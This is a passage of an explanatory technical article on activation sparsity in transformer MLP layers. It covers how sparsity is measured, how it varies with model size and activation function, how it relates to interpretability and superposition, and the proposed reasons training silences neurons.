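# Activation sparsity in large transformers: how it arises, how it is increased for cheaper inference, and whether it makes neurons easier to interpret

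## What does it mean for a transformer's activations to be sparse?

Activation sparsity is the tendency of a neural network to leave most of its internal units at or near zero on any given input. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, often called a feed-forward layer, which works on each token's vector separately. Both layers add their output to the token's running vector, known as the residual stream.

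Research on activation sparsity concentrates on the MLP layers because they hold most of the model's parameters. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) counts about 4d² parameters in a standard attention layer and 8d² in a standard MLP layer, where d is the width of the model's vectors. In larger models the MLP layers also account for over 80% of the arithmetic, according to *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026). Engineers care about zeros in these layers because a unit at zero need not be computed. Interpretability researchers care because a unit that is on for few inputs might be easier to describe.

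### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

The MLP layer of the original transformer multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out constant bias terms, the whole operation is a sum over neurons:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{act}(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here x is the token's vector, act is the activation function, and m is the hidden width, or number of neurons in the layer. Neuron i has an input vector k_i and an output vector v_i. The input vector determines when the neuron fires, since the dot product k_i · x is large when x points in a similar direction. The layer multiplies v_i by the value act returns and adds the result to its output, so a neuron adds nothing when that value is 0. The hidden width is usually several times the width of the token's vector. For example, the base-size models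 in Li, You and colleagues (2023), *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, have token vectors of width 768 and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer.

Geva and colleagues treat the layer as a memory, calling k_i a key and v_i a value. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. A key matches some pattern in the text so far, and its value pushes the prediction towards the words likely to come next. In their example, a key is triggered by text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favours "while". On this reading, the hidden width is the number of memories in the layer. The 16-layer model they studied has 4,096 per layer, or 65,536 in total.

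Most recent language models use a gated MLP instead, a form that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions. Each neuron now has two input vectors, and its value is a product:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{act}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

The vectors g_i together form the gate projection, the u_i the up projection and the v_i the down projection. To offset the parameters added by the third matrix, Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048, which kept the total the same. Held-out log-perplexity, an error measure for which lower is better, fell from 1.677 for the plain ReLU layer to 1.636 for the SwiGLU variant. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

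Gating makes it harder to say when a neuron is active. A neuron's value is the product of the gate and the up projection. Because the up projection has no activation function, this value can be strongly negative, and a strongly negative value changes the layer's output as much as a strongly positive one. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) counts a neuron as active only when its value is positive. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute value instead. The two conventions can give different counts for the same layer on the same token.

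### Exact zeros and near zeros

Whether a layer has any zeros to count depends on the activation function. Three are in common use:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z),\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. ReLU makes a hard decision by sign: every negative input becomes exactly zero. GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced, scales its input smoothly instead, and so does SiLU, the function inside SwiGLU (where it goes by the name Swish). At an input of −3, ReLU returns 0, GELU about −0.004 and SiLU about −0.14. SiLU reaches its lowest point, roughly −0.28, at an input near −1.28 and then creeps back towards zero as the input falls further, as Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) describe in their paper on the function.

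Sparsity in a ReLU layer can be measured by counting zeros. Li and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in a vision transformer so that they could do this, and accuracy on a large image-classification task fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%. A GELU or SiLU layer has practically no exact zeros, even when most of its values are tiny, so measuring its sparsity requires choosing a threshold below which a value counts as small enough.

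Szatkowski and colleagues use a top-p rule, which ranks a layer's activations by absolute size, keeps the largest until they make up a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose eight neurons have absolute values 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 10. With p = 0.9 the rule keeps three neurons, so the layer is 62.5% sparse on that token. With p = 0.95 it keeps four, so the layer is 50% sparse. To avoid choosing p arbitrarily, they raise the sparsity until the model's performance on a set of tasks falls by 1%, and call the level reached critical sparsity. This is a sensible measure of how many activations can be zeroed with little loss in performance, but it is not directly comparable with the sparsity of a ReLU layer, which is the share of activations that are already zero.

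In a gated MLP, it also matters whether the cut-off is applied to the gate value or to its product with the up projection. A SiLU gate value of −0.14 looks negligible, but if the up projection returns 10 for the same neuron, the product is −1.4. A ReLU gate avoids this problem because a gate value of zero always makes the product zero. Cetin and colleagues returned to ReLU on the gate for their sparse models, and could then skip the up and down projections of every neuron with a zero gate value without approximation.

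### Counting by token, by neuron and by weight

Ye and colleagues picture a layer's activity as a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. Here is such a table for an invented ReLU layer with eight neurons and four tokens from different texts.

| Token | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 | N6 | N7 | N8 | Silent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 8 |
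| "sleeps" | 1.1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 8 |
| "Rome" | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 8 |
| "=" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 5 of 8 |
| **Firing rate** | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | |

Each row gives the per-token sparsity, which is 62.5% for all four tokens. Each column gives a neuron's firing rate, the share of tokens on which it is active. The rates range from 100% for N1 to 0% for N8, which is dead, at least on this text. The average firing rate, 37.5%, must equal the average share of active neurons per token, since both are 12 active cells out of 32. We can infer little else about the firing rates from the per-token sparsity. In another layer, N1, N2 and N3 might fire on every token and the other five neurons on none. Its per-token sparsity would also be 62.5%, but no neuron would change state between tokens, and an engineer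 could permanently delete the five that never fire.

Li and colleagues recognized that their counts of zeros did not rule out this possibility, so they checked it on a trained T5 model, an early language model from Google. Over 409,600 token positions, a few neurons in the first MLP layer fired about half the time, while around 93.5% fired less than a tenth of the time. None was dead, but the least active neuron fired on only about 0.001% of positions, or about four tokens. It could easily have appeared dead in a smaller sample, so whether a neuron counts as dead depends on the text used to test it.

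Weight sparsity is a separate property. It is the share of zeros among the model's parameters, which stay the same whatever the input. A neuron with input weights (0, 0, 2, 0) has 75% of them at zero but still fires on every token whose third input coordinate is positive, while a neuron with no zero weights may fire once in ten thousand tokens. Some of the more striking recent results on interpretability concern zero weights, so they are not evidence about silent neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that models trained with most weights at zero carry out simple tasks with circuits (the parts of the network that suffice for the task) roughly 16 times smaller than those of comparable ordinary models. The two properties are not wholly independent, since raising weight sparsity in those models also made the activations in the residual stream sparser.

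Many large models also have sparsity at a coarser scale. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small router picks a few experts to run, and the model skips the rest. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs, usually weighted by the router. The active-expert fraction is the number of experts chosen divided by the number available. Suppose a layer has 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each and the router picks four. The model then computes 4,000 of the layer's 64,000 neurons, and if a tenth of those fire, only 400 neurons, about 0.6% of the layer, contribute to the output for that token. Because routing skips whole groups of neurons without computing their activations, it is much easier to use to speed up inference than scattered zeros are.

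### Features, neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers call the things a neuron might represent *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is inside a LaTeX bracket". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered "any function of the input", which is too broad, and "any property humans can understand", which excludes properties a model might discover before we do. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

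A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. N2 in the table above looks monosemantic because it fires on two names of capital cities, but four tokens are too few to confirm this. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that most strongly triggered each of 160 keys. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. Some of those patterns may be aspects of one broader feature, so the average number of unrelated features per key may be lower.

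Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. A layer with n neurons has at most n directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. If a network gives each feature its own direction, it can therefore store more features than it has neurons, and each neuron helps represent several. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, the features interfere with one another. In one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, five features share two dimensions, arranged as the points of a pentagon. When one feature is active, a reading along a neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, although the neighbouring feature is absent. A ReLU with a small negative bias can remove that false signal. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active at once, the readings add up to 0.62 and some of the signal leaks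 through. Superposition is therefore useful only when features rarely occur together. In work on superposition, "sparse" often describes the features, which are rare in the data, rather than the neurons.

If features lie along directions that no single neuron marks out, a researcher can try to recover the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activation vector a as a sum of a few learned directions:

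$$a\approx b+\sum_j s_j(a)\,d_j$$

Each d_j is a direction, b is a constant, and the strengths s_j(a) come from a linear map followed by a ReLU. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero on any one token. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions to an MLP layer of 512 neurons. The formula has the same shape as the MLP layer itself, but an SAE is used to interpret a model, and running one adds computation.

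An ordinary neuron at zero saves computation because it contributes nothing to the sum at the start of this section, so its output vector can stay unread. It is much less clear whether a neuron that rarely fires has a single meaning. N2 and N3 in the table fire equally often and on equally sparse tokens, so counting zeros can't distinguish them, yet N2 fires on two capitals and N3 on a verb and an equals sign. Bricken and colleagues even trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could fire at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons. On the other hand, when Ye and colleagues ran tests designed for SAEs on the ordinary MLP neurons of several language models, the neurons scored in much the same range as the SAEs.

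## How sparse do trained transformers become on their own?

In a trained transformer with ReLU in its MLP layers, usually more than 80% of the neurons are exactly zero on a given token, and in many models more than 90% are. Researchers call this sparsity emergent because it appears without any change to the loss or architecture meant to produce it, whereas induced sparsity is produced on purpose. Most current language models use SiLU or GELU and have almost no exact zeros, so the best figures for them measure how much zeroing the model can tolerate. In the pretrained models that Szatkowski and colleagues tested, between 44% and 74% of neuron values could be set to zero before accuracy fell by more than 1%.

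### The first measurements

Earlier work had noticed that trained transformers have sparse activations, but Li and colleagues checked far more thoroughly how general the pattern is. Their main example is T5-Base, which they trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. In an untrained ReLU layer, about 50% of neurons are active, because random weights give a neuron a positive input about as often as a negative one. By the end of training, the average across the model's 24 MLP layers had fallen to 2.7% (the paper's abstract gives 3.0%), with 12.0% of neurons active in the densest layer and 1.1% in the sparsest. Since each layer has 3,072 neurons, an average layer went from about 1,500 active neurons per token to about 80. The percentage fell early in training and then stayed fairly stable.

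Different tokens activate different neurons. In the first layer of T5's encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, most neurons fire rarely, but 99% fire on more than 1% of tokens. The other layers have a similar distribution.

ViT-B/16, an image model with MLP layers of the same size, ended training with 6.3% of its neurons active. Two sizes of BERT, an older language model from Google, ended with less than 10% active. These percentages hardly changed when Li and colleagues measured T5 on held-out text, or when they trained the image model on a tenth as many images. Training on random labels did not remove the sparsity either. Every layer was sparse, though the first few and last few layers tended to be denser than those in between.

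In BERT, the inputs to the activation function were centred on zero at the start of training but soon shifted below it, so ReLU set most of them to zero. The same shift appeared with GELU in place of ReLU, so ReLU's hard cut-off is not needed to push the inputs negative. With tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs alike apart from the sign, the inputs had a different distribution. That network was not sparse and was less accurate.

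MLP-Mixer is an image network that replaces attention with MLPs that mix information between patches of the image. These mixing layers stayed dense, with more than half their neurons still active after training. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the layers were too narrow, with only 384 neurons each. The network's other MLPs, which work on each patch separately, were about as sparse as the image transformer's in the first four layers and mostly denser after that.

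### More layers and more neurons

Li and colleagues also trained versions of T5 that differed only in depth or only in the number of neurons per MLP layer. In a 32-layer version, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer of the shallower versions was that sparse.

Adding neurons to each layer lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number. With invented figures, a layer might go from 3% of 3,000 neurons to 2% of 6,000, raising the number of active neurons from 90 to 120. The wider layer is sparser but still requires more computation per token. Papers on the subject nearly always report the percentage, so a statement that larger models are sparser doesn't rule out that they use more neurons.

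### Dead neurons in OPT

Meta's OPT models, released in 2022, also use ReLU, but some of their sparsity is less useful because it comes from dead neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters and recorded which neurons ever fired. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more of them, and their remaining neurons also fired less often.

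By contrast, Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in T5, using a sample about a fiftieth of the size. A larger sample gives a rarely active neuron more chances to fire, so sample size cannot explain the difference. The cause could be the models' size, architecture or training, all of which differ.

Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers mostly detect shallow patterns, such as particular words. These are few enough that a large model can give many of them their own neurons. The later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so they cannot dedicate neurons in the same way. This plausibly explains why living neurons in the early layers fire rarely. It is a less convincing explanation for neurons that never fire, unless they respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens, which Voita and colleagues accept they cannot rule out.

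Dead neurons raise a layer's sparsity without making its activity more selective. Suppose 70% of a layer's neurons are dead and the rest each fire on 5% of tokens. The layer is 98.5% sparse, but deleting the dead neurons would make it 95% sparse without changing its output. Sparsity figures for old ReLU models can therefore overstate how much the set of active neurons depends on the input. SiLU models have no equally simple test for dead neurons, because their activations are almost never exactly zero.

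### Recent models with exact zeros

Some recent models again use an activation function with exact zeros, the squared ReLU, max(0, z)². It is zero wherever ReLU is zero, so sparsity can still be measured by counting zeros. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured two such models in *BitSparse* while developing a way to store activations in less memory during training.

Nemotron-H-8B is an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia that uses Mamba layers, another way to carry information between tokens, in place of most attention layers. On average, 92.73% of the activations in its MLP layers were zero. Each of those layers has 21,504 neurons, so about 1,560 are active on a typical token. The percentage of zeros varied little across 256 batches of evaluation text, and the lowest batch average was 91.76%.

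In the other model, a 162-million-parameter transformer, the share of zeros started at about 50% and rose quickly to 82% in a run of 3,350 training steps. T5 started at the same level for the same reason. The gap between 82% and 92.73% cannot be attributed to size, because the two models also differ in architecture and in how long they trained. These measurements do show that emergent sparsity is not limited to the encoder-decoder and image models of a few years ago.

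### Models without exact zeros

Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity, the largest share of activations that can be set to zero for a 1% loss of accuracy, in SiLU and GELU models, which make up most of the field. They applied their top-p rule with the same p in every layer, did no retraining, and averaged the results over nine tasks, such as answering science questions and completing passages. A rule that keeps a fixed number of activations gave almost the same results.

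The table gives critical sparsity for neuron values (gate times up projection). Instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests.

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 6,912 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 15,360 | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 21,504 | 74.1% | 84.1% |
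| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 44.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 8,192 | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 4,864 | 46.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 8,960 | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 11,008 | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18,944 | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 13,824 | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 27,648 | 65.7% | 68.8% |

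In Gemma 3 and Llama 3, critical sparsity rises with each increase in model size. In Gemma 3, as in T5, the number of neurons in use also rises, from about 3,400 per layer in the smallest model to about 5,600 in the largest. In Llama 3, it falls from about 4,600 in the 1B model to 4,100 in the 3B model, because both have the same number of neurons per layer but the 3B has a higher critical sparsity. It then rises to about 6,900 in the 8B model. Qwen2.5 is less regular. Its 3B model has a higher critical sparsity than its 7B and 32B models, which Szatkowski and colleagues attribute to Qwen's dimensions growing unevenly from one size to the next.

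Instruction tuning raised critical sparsity in nearly every Gemma and Llama model, by about 10 points in the largest of each, but lowered it in four of the six Qwen models, with an 11-point drop in the 3B. The Qwen results contradict their claim that the differences between pretrained and instruction-tuned models are consistent across all the architectures they tested.

Critical sparsity needs a baseline, because almost any vector can lose its smallest entries without much harm. In a long list of normally distributed random numbers, the smallest 30% by absolute size make up only about 7% of the total. Szatkowski and colleagues ran the same test on the vectors that enter the MLP layers, which have not just passed through an activation function and have no particular reason to be sparse. In the pretrained Gemma models, the critical sparsity of these vectors was between 28.5% and 50.8%. It was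 no higher for the gate values at most model sizes, with 22.8% in the smallest model and 53.0% in the largest. Only the neuron values were clearly higher, by more than 20 percentage points at every size. Critical sparsity therefore partly measures general robustness to small errors, and the 74.1% for Gemma 3 27B does not mean that 74.1% of its neurons are silent as Nemotron's are.

The result also depends on the task. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Its critical sparsity for neuron values ranged from 50.8% on a test of pronouns to 83.3% on a test of physical common sense. On three tasks used to test both models, LLaDA's critical sparsity was only slightly higher than that of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same architecture. LLaDA averaged 68.1% over ten tasks and Llama averaged 51.9%, but most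 of the tasks behind the two averages were different.

Mixture-of-experts models have neuron-level sparsity in addition to the sparsity from routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, the chosen experts tolerated at least as much zeroing of their activations as ordinary MLP layers do.

### Does sparsity grow with size?

Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that frontier models will become sparser as they grow. The most careful scaling study, *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024), points to a different conclusion. Luo, Song and colleagues trained matched ReLU and SiLU models with gated MLPs at five sizes from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and then a ReLU model with 2.4 billion.

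To compare the two functions they needed a measure that works for both. Write n_i for what neuron i adds to the layer's output, that is, its value multiplied by its output vector. If the model skips a set D of neurons, the relative error in the layer's output is

$$\frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i\in D} n_i \right\rVert}{\left\lVert f(x) \right\rVert}$$

The method skips the neurons with the smallest contributions, setting the cut-off in each layer so that the resulting error is the same throughout the model. It then raises the error until perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rises by 1%. The share of neurons skipped at that point is the sparsity. Unlike the top-p rule, this method accounts for the length of the output vector, so a neuron with a small value and a long output vector may still count as active.

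The measure gives higher sparsity than counting zeros, even in ReLU models. In the 0.8B ReLU model, the share of neurons counted as active was 61% lower than the share that were non-zero, so if 7% are active on this measure, about 18% are non-zero. The figures that follow are therefore not comparable with those for T5 or Nemotron.

#### The effect of more training data

Sparsity moved in opposite directions in the two kinds of model. With more training data, ReLU models became sparser and SiLU models denser. Luo and colleagues fitted a curve to the share A of active neurons in each case, with D the number of training tokens in billions:

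$$A_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(D)=A_0+e^{\,b-cD^{\alpha}},\qquad A_{\mathrm{SiLU}}(D)=A_0-\frac{c}{D^{\alpha}}$$

Both curves level off at A₀, the share of neurons that would be active with unlimited data. For the 1.2B ReLU model, the fitted curve gives 9.8% active after 10 billion tokens, 9.2% after 100 billion and 7.8% in the limit. For the SiLU model of the same size, it gives 32.4%, 37.6% and 38.2%. Sparsity settled much later than the training loss, so a model whose loss has almost stopped falling may still be changing which neurons it uses.

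#### The effect of depth

Luo and colleagues trained nine 0.1B ReLU models with different ratios of vector width to number of layers. The share of active neurons stayed at around 8% for ratios above about 114, but below that it fell steadily as the models became narrower and deeper. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for depth. However, very deep and narrow models were harder to train and performed worse, so Luo and colleagues recommend the smallest ratio that still trains well, which was about 74 for the 0.1B model.

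#### The effect of parameter count

When they kept the shape roughly constant, the number of parameters made little difference. These are the fitted limits for the share of active neurons:

| | 0.1B | 0.2B | 0.4B | 0.8B | 1.2B | 2.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.1% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| SiLU | 40.9% | 39.0% | 38.5% | 38.3% | 38.2% | – |

As model size increased from 0.1B to 1.2B parameters, the ReLU models became slightly denser and the SiLU models slightly sparser. The 2.4B model, trained on nearly 800 billion tokens, had a sparsity between those of the two smallest models. Luo and colleagues also checked each of 71,549 vocabulary tokens and found that most activate about the same share of neurons in a small model as in a large one.

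Smaller models approached their final density faster, which can distort comparisons between model sizes. Early in training, a large SiLU model is further below its final density than a small one, so it looks sparser than it will end up. On the fitted curves, the densities of the 0.1B and 1.2B SiLU models differ by about 5 percentage points after 10 billion tokens, but only about 2.5 after 1 trillion.

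#### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement with Li and colleagues may arise because the two papers' models grow in different ways. T5-Base has four MLP neurons for every dimension of the token's vector, the 3B version has 16, and the 11B version has 64, so T5 models grow largely by adding neurons to each layer. Li and colleagues' experiment showed that adding neurons lowers the percentage that are active. Luo and colleagues kept the ratio at 2.5 in every model. Both results can be right if adding neurons alone makes a layer sparser but enlarging the vector and the layer together does not.

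Gemma 3 does not fit this explanation. Its 1B model has six neurons per dimension and the others have four, so the larger models should, if anything, be denser. Its ratio of width to depth also rises with model size, from 44 to 87, and in Luo and colleagues' experiments, models with a higher ratio had more active neurons. In Qwen2.5, critical sparsity drops by 10 points between the 3B and 7B models, where the ratio more than doubles, as their result would predict. But it also drops between the 14B and 32B models, where the ratio falls from 107 to 80.

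Two explanations for Gemma remain plausible. The trend might appear mainly above 2.4 billion parameters, where Luo and colleagues have no data. Or larger models might have more redundancy, so they lose less accuracy when a given share of their activations is removed. Szatkowski and colleagues have some evidence for redundancy. They found that the effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions they spread over, shrinks relative to the available dimensions as models grow. If redundancy is the reason, the larger Gemma models can do without their weaker neurons more easily, which is useful to an engineer but does not mean that those neurons are inactive.

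Model size affects sparsity much less than the choice of activation function does. In Luo and colleagues' models, going from 0.1B to 1.2B parameters changed the limit by less than 3 percentage points, while replacing ReLU with SiLU at the same size changed it by at least 30.

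## Why does training silence most neurons?

Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, tends to reduce the output of active neurons at the start of training. The weights are still random then, so most of what an active neuron contributes is noise, and reducing it lowers the error on average. Researchers have proved this for simplified networks and have seen signs of it in larger ones. It is much less clear why the effect is strong enough to leave under 3% of T5's neurons active, or why it lasts long after the weights have stopped being random. The main proposed explanations for the rest of training involve noise in the updates and a bias towards solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights.

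### Training on random data

Li and colleagues first tested three explanations that don't involve gradient descent. Labels sort images into classes, so a network that has learned the classes might need only a few neurons for each. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so a network might be able to describe them compactly. Large networks have more capacity than they need, so they might fit their training data with a fraction of their neurons.

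If one of these explanations is right, removing the supposed cause should make the activations dense. Li and colleagues trained their image transformer, ViT, on data that lacked each supposed cause in turn. They removed the information in the labels by replacing 50%, 70% or all of them with random ones. They removed the structure in the images by replacing every image with random pixels. They made fitting impossible by generating a new random image and label for every training example, so the network never saw the same pair twice.

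| Training data | Neurons active after training |
|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | Under 10% in every layer; early layers sparser than normal, later ones denser |
| Random images | Under 10% in every layer; first four layers sparser than normal, last few denser |
| Unlimited random images and labels | First four layers sparser than normal; middle layers roughly 10% to 20% |

The network became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. In every experiment, the share of neurons active after training was far below the 50% active before it. Most neurons fell silent even on the unlimited data, which had no informative labels, no image structure and nothing the network could memorize, so sparsity requires none of the three.

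The training data affect how sparse a network becomes. The middle layers were considerably denser when trained on unlimited random data than on real images, so the ability to fit the data may explain some of the sparsity in those layers. The experiments can't show that a model trained on real data becomes sparse for the same reason as one trained on noise.

Li and colleagues ran similar tests on much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of 32 to 131,072 neurons. On a fixed set of random images, the share of active neurons rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit the data, and then fell. On unlimited random data, the share was close to zero. This makes sense because the best response to an unpredictable label is to give every class the same probability, as a network with no active neurons does. It is unclear why the middle layers of ViT showed the opposite pattern.

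### What the first update does to an active neuron

Having found no sufficient cause in the data, Li and colleagues turned to the training process and proved a theorem about its first step. It concerns a network that ends in a ReLU layer followed by a matrix. Write p_i for the input to neuron i's activation function, known as its pre-activation, and v_i for its output vector, so the network's output is

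$$f=\sum_j \sigma(p_j)\,v_j$$

where σ is ReLU. Suppose the loss is the squared error ½‖f − y‖², where y is the target. Raising the pre-activation of an active neuron moves the output along v_i, so the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}=v_i\cdot(f-y)=p_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(p_j)\,v_i\cdot v_j-v_i\cdot y$$

Before training, the output vectors are random. The theorem assumes that they average to zero, that those of different neurons are uncorrelated, and that none of them depends on the target. Now average over the random choice of output vectors. The last term vanishes because v_i has no tendency to point towards the target or away from it. The middle term vanishes because the output vectors are uncorrelated. Only the first term is left:

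$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right]=p_i\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2>0$$

A positive gradient means that raising the pre-activation would increase the loss, so gradient descent lowers it.

For example, suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of 2, a target of 1, and an output weight that is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. If the weight is 0.5, the output is correct and the gradient is 0. If it is −0.5, the output is −1 and the gradient is (−0.5) × (−2) = 1. The average gradient is 0.5, which matches the formula's value of 2 × 0.25.

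Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss used to train classifiers and language models. The squared-error calculation also extends to other activation functions, where the expected gradient becomes

$$\sigma'(p_i)\,\sigma(p_i)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2$$

The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1, so its value and slope are always positive, and the formula implies a downward push on every neuron. Tanh has the same sign as its input, so the formula implies a push towards zero from both sides, which shrinks activations without silencing neurons. Both predictions match what Li and colleagues saw in BERT, where pre-activations also shifted negative with sigmoid but not with tanh. This is encouraging because the theorem covers only ReLU.

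However, the theorem applies only before the first update. After that, the output vectors depend on the targets, and a neuron whose output vector points towards the target may reduce the loss by firing more. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer. The expected push is proportional to the pre-activation, so it shrinks as a neuron approaches zero. The theorem therefore does not explain why T5 kept getting sparser after the first update, or why it stayed sparse.

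### Negative weights in deeper layers

*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to every layer of a ReLU network. For a fixed input, each later ReLU layer passes some values on and blocks the rest, so everything between a neuron and the output acts as one matrix, which gives the neuron an effective output vector. Shvetsov and colleagues argue that these vectors are never negatively correlated on average, so the middle term in the gradient can only add to the downward push.

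They also describe how this push could silence a neuron instead of making it fire more weakly. The gradient on a weight is the gradient on the neuron's pre-activation multiplied by the weight's input. If that input comes from an earlier ReLU, it is never negative, so the weight tends to fall. The neuron uses the same weights for every input to the model, so lower weights also reduce its pre-activation on other inputs, sometimes to below zero.

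To test this theory, a five-layer MLP was trained on random inputs and random targets. The average weight became negative with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, except in the first layer. The theory predicts this exception, because the first layer's inputs have not passed through an activation function.

The exception is a problem for transformers because an MLP layer takes its input from the residual stream, usually after a normalization step, so its inputs can have either sign. In a 124-million-parameter GPT model that Shvetsov and colleagues trained, these inputs were roughly symmetric around zero, yet about 89% of the pre-activations were negative with both ReLU and GELU. Training could still push pre-activations down through bias terms or through a direction that most token vectors share, but their proof covers neither possibility.

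Other results suggest that falling weights are not the whole explanation:

- In MaxViT, an image model that combines attention with convolutions, the average weight rose slightly with GELU and SiLU, but about 70% of pre-activations were still negative. Shvetsov and colleagues suspect an interaction with batch normalization, which recentres a neuron's values using the average over a batch of examples.
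- In a small MLP, adding a skip connection, which carries a layer's input past it, hardly changed how the weights drifted but cut ReLU sparsity from about 60% to 40%. Transformers have skip connections around every MLP layer and are much sparser than this.
- In ResNet, a convolutional image network with batch normalization, only about 44% of pre-activations were negative, which Shvetsov and colleagues attribute to the recentring. But when Li and colleagues removed batch normalization from a ResNet, sparsity changed little in most layers. They had to lower the learning rate and alter the network to do this, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

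Given these results, Shvetsov and colleagues overstate the role of weight drift when they call it "the precise mechanistic cause" of activation sparsity. The drift should also weaken as a layer becomes sparse, rather than reinforce itself as they describe, because a silent ReLU neuron receives no gradient. In one of their experiments, a small GELU network that kept only its largest 10% of activations had an average gradient near zero, and its weights barely drifted.

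They argue informally that the early drift might last because gradients shrink during training. Gradients are largest at the start, when the network makes its worst errors, and are too small to undo the drift by the time the network predicts well. This fits the early drop in T5, but it does not explain why Luo and colleagues' ReLU models kept getting sparser, and their SiLU models denser, over many billions of tokens.

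### Noise from large learning rates

Later in training, noise in the updates may help silence neurons. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each update from a few examples, so the update is partly random. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) studied large learning rates, which make each update larger. The weights then jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other instead of settling at the bottom. The loss stops falling for a while, which keeps the noise large because the noise grows with the loss.

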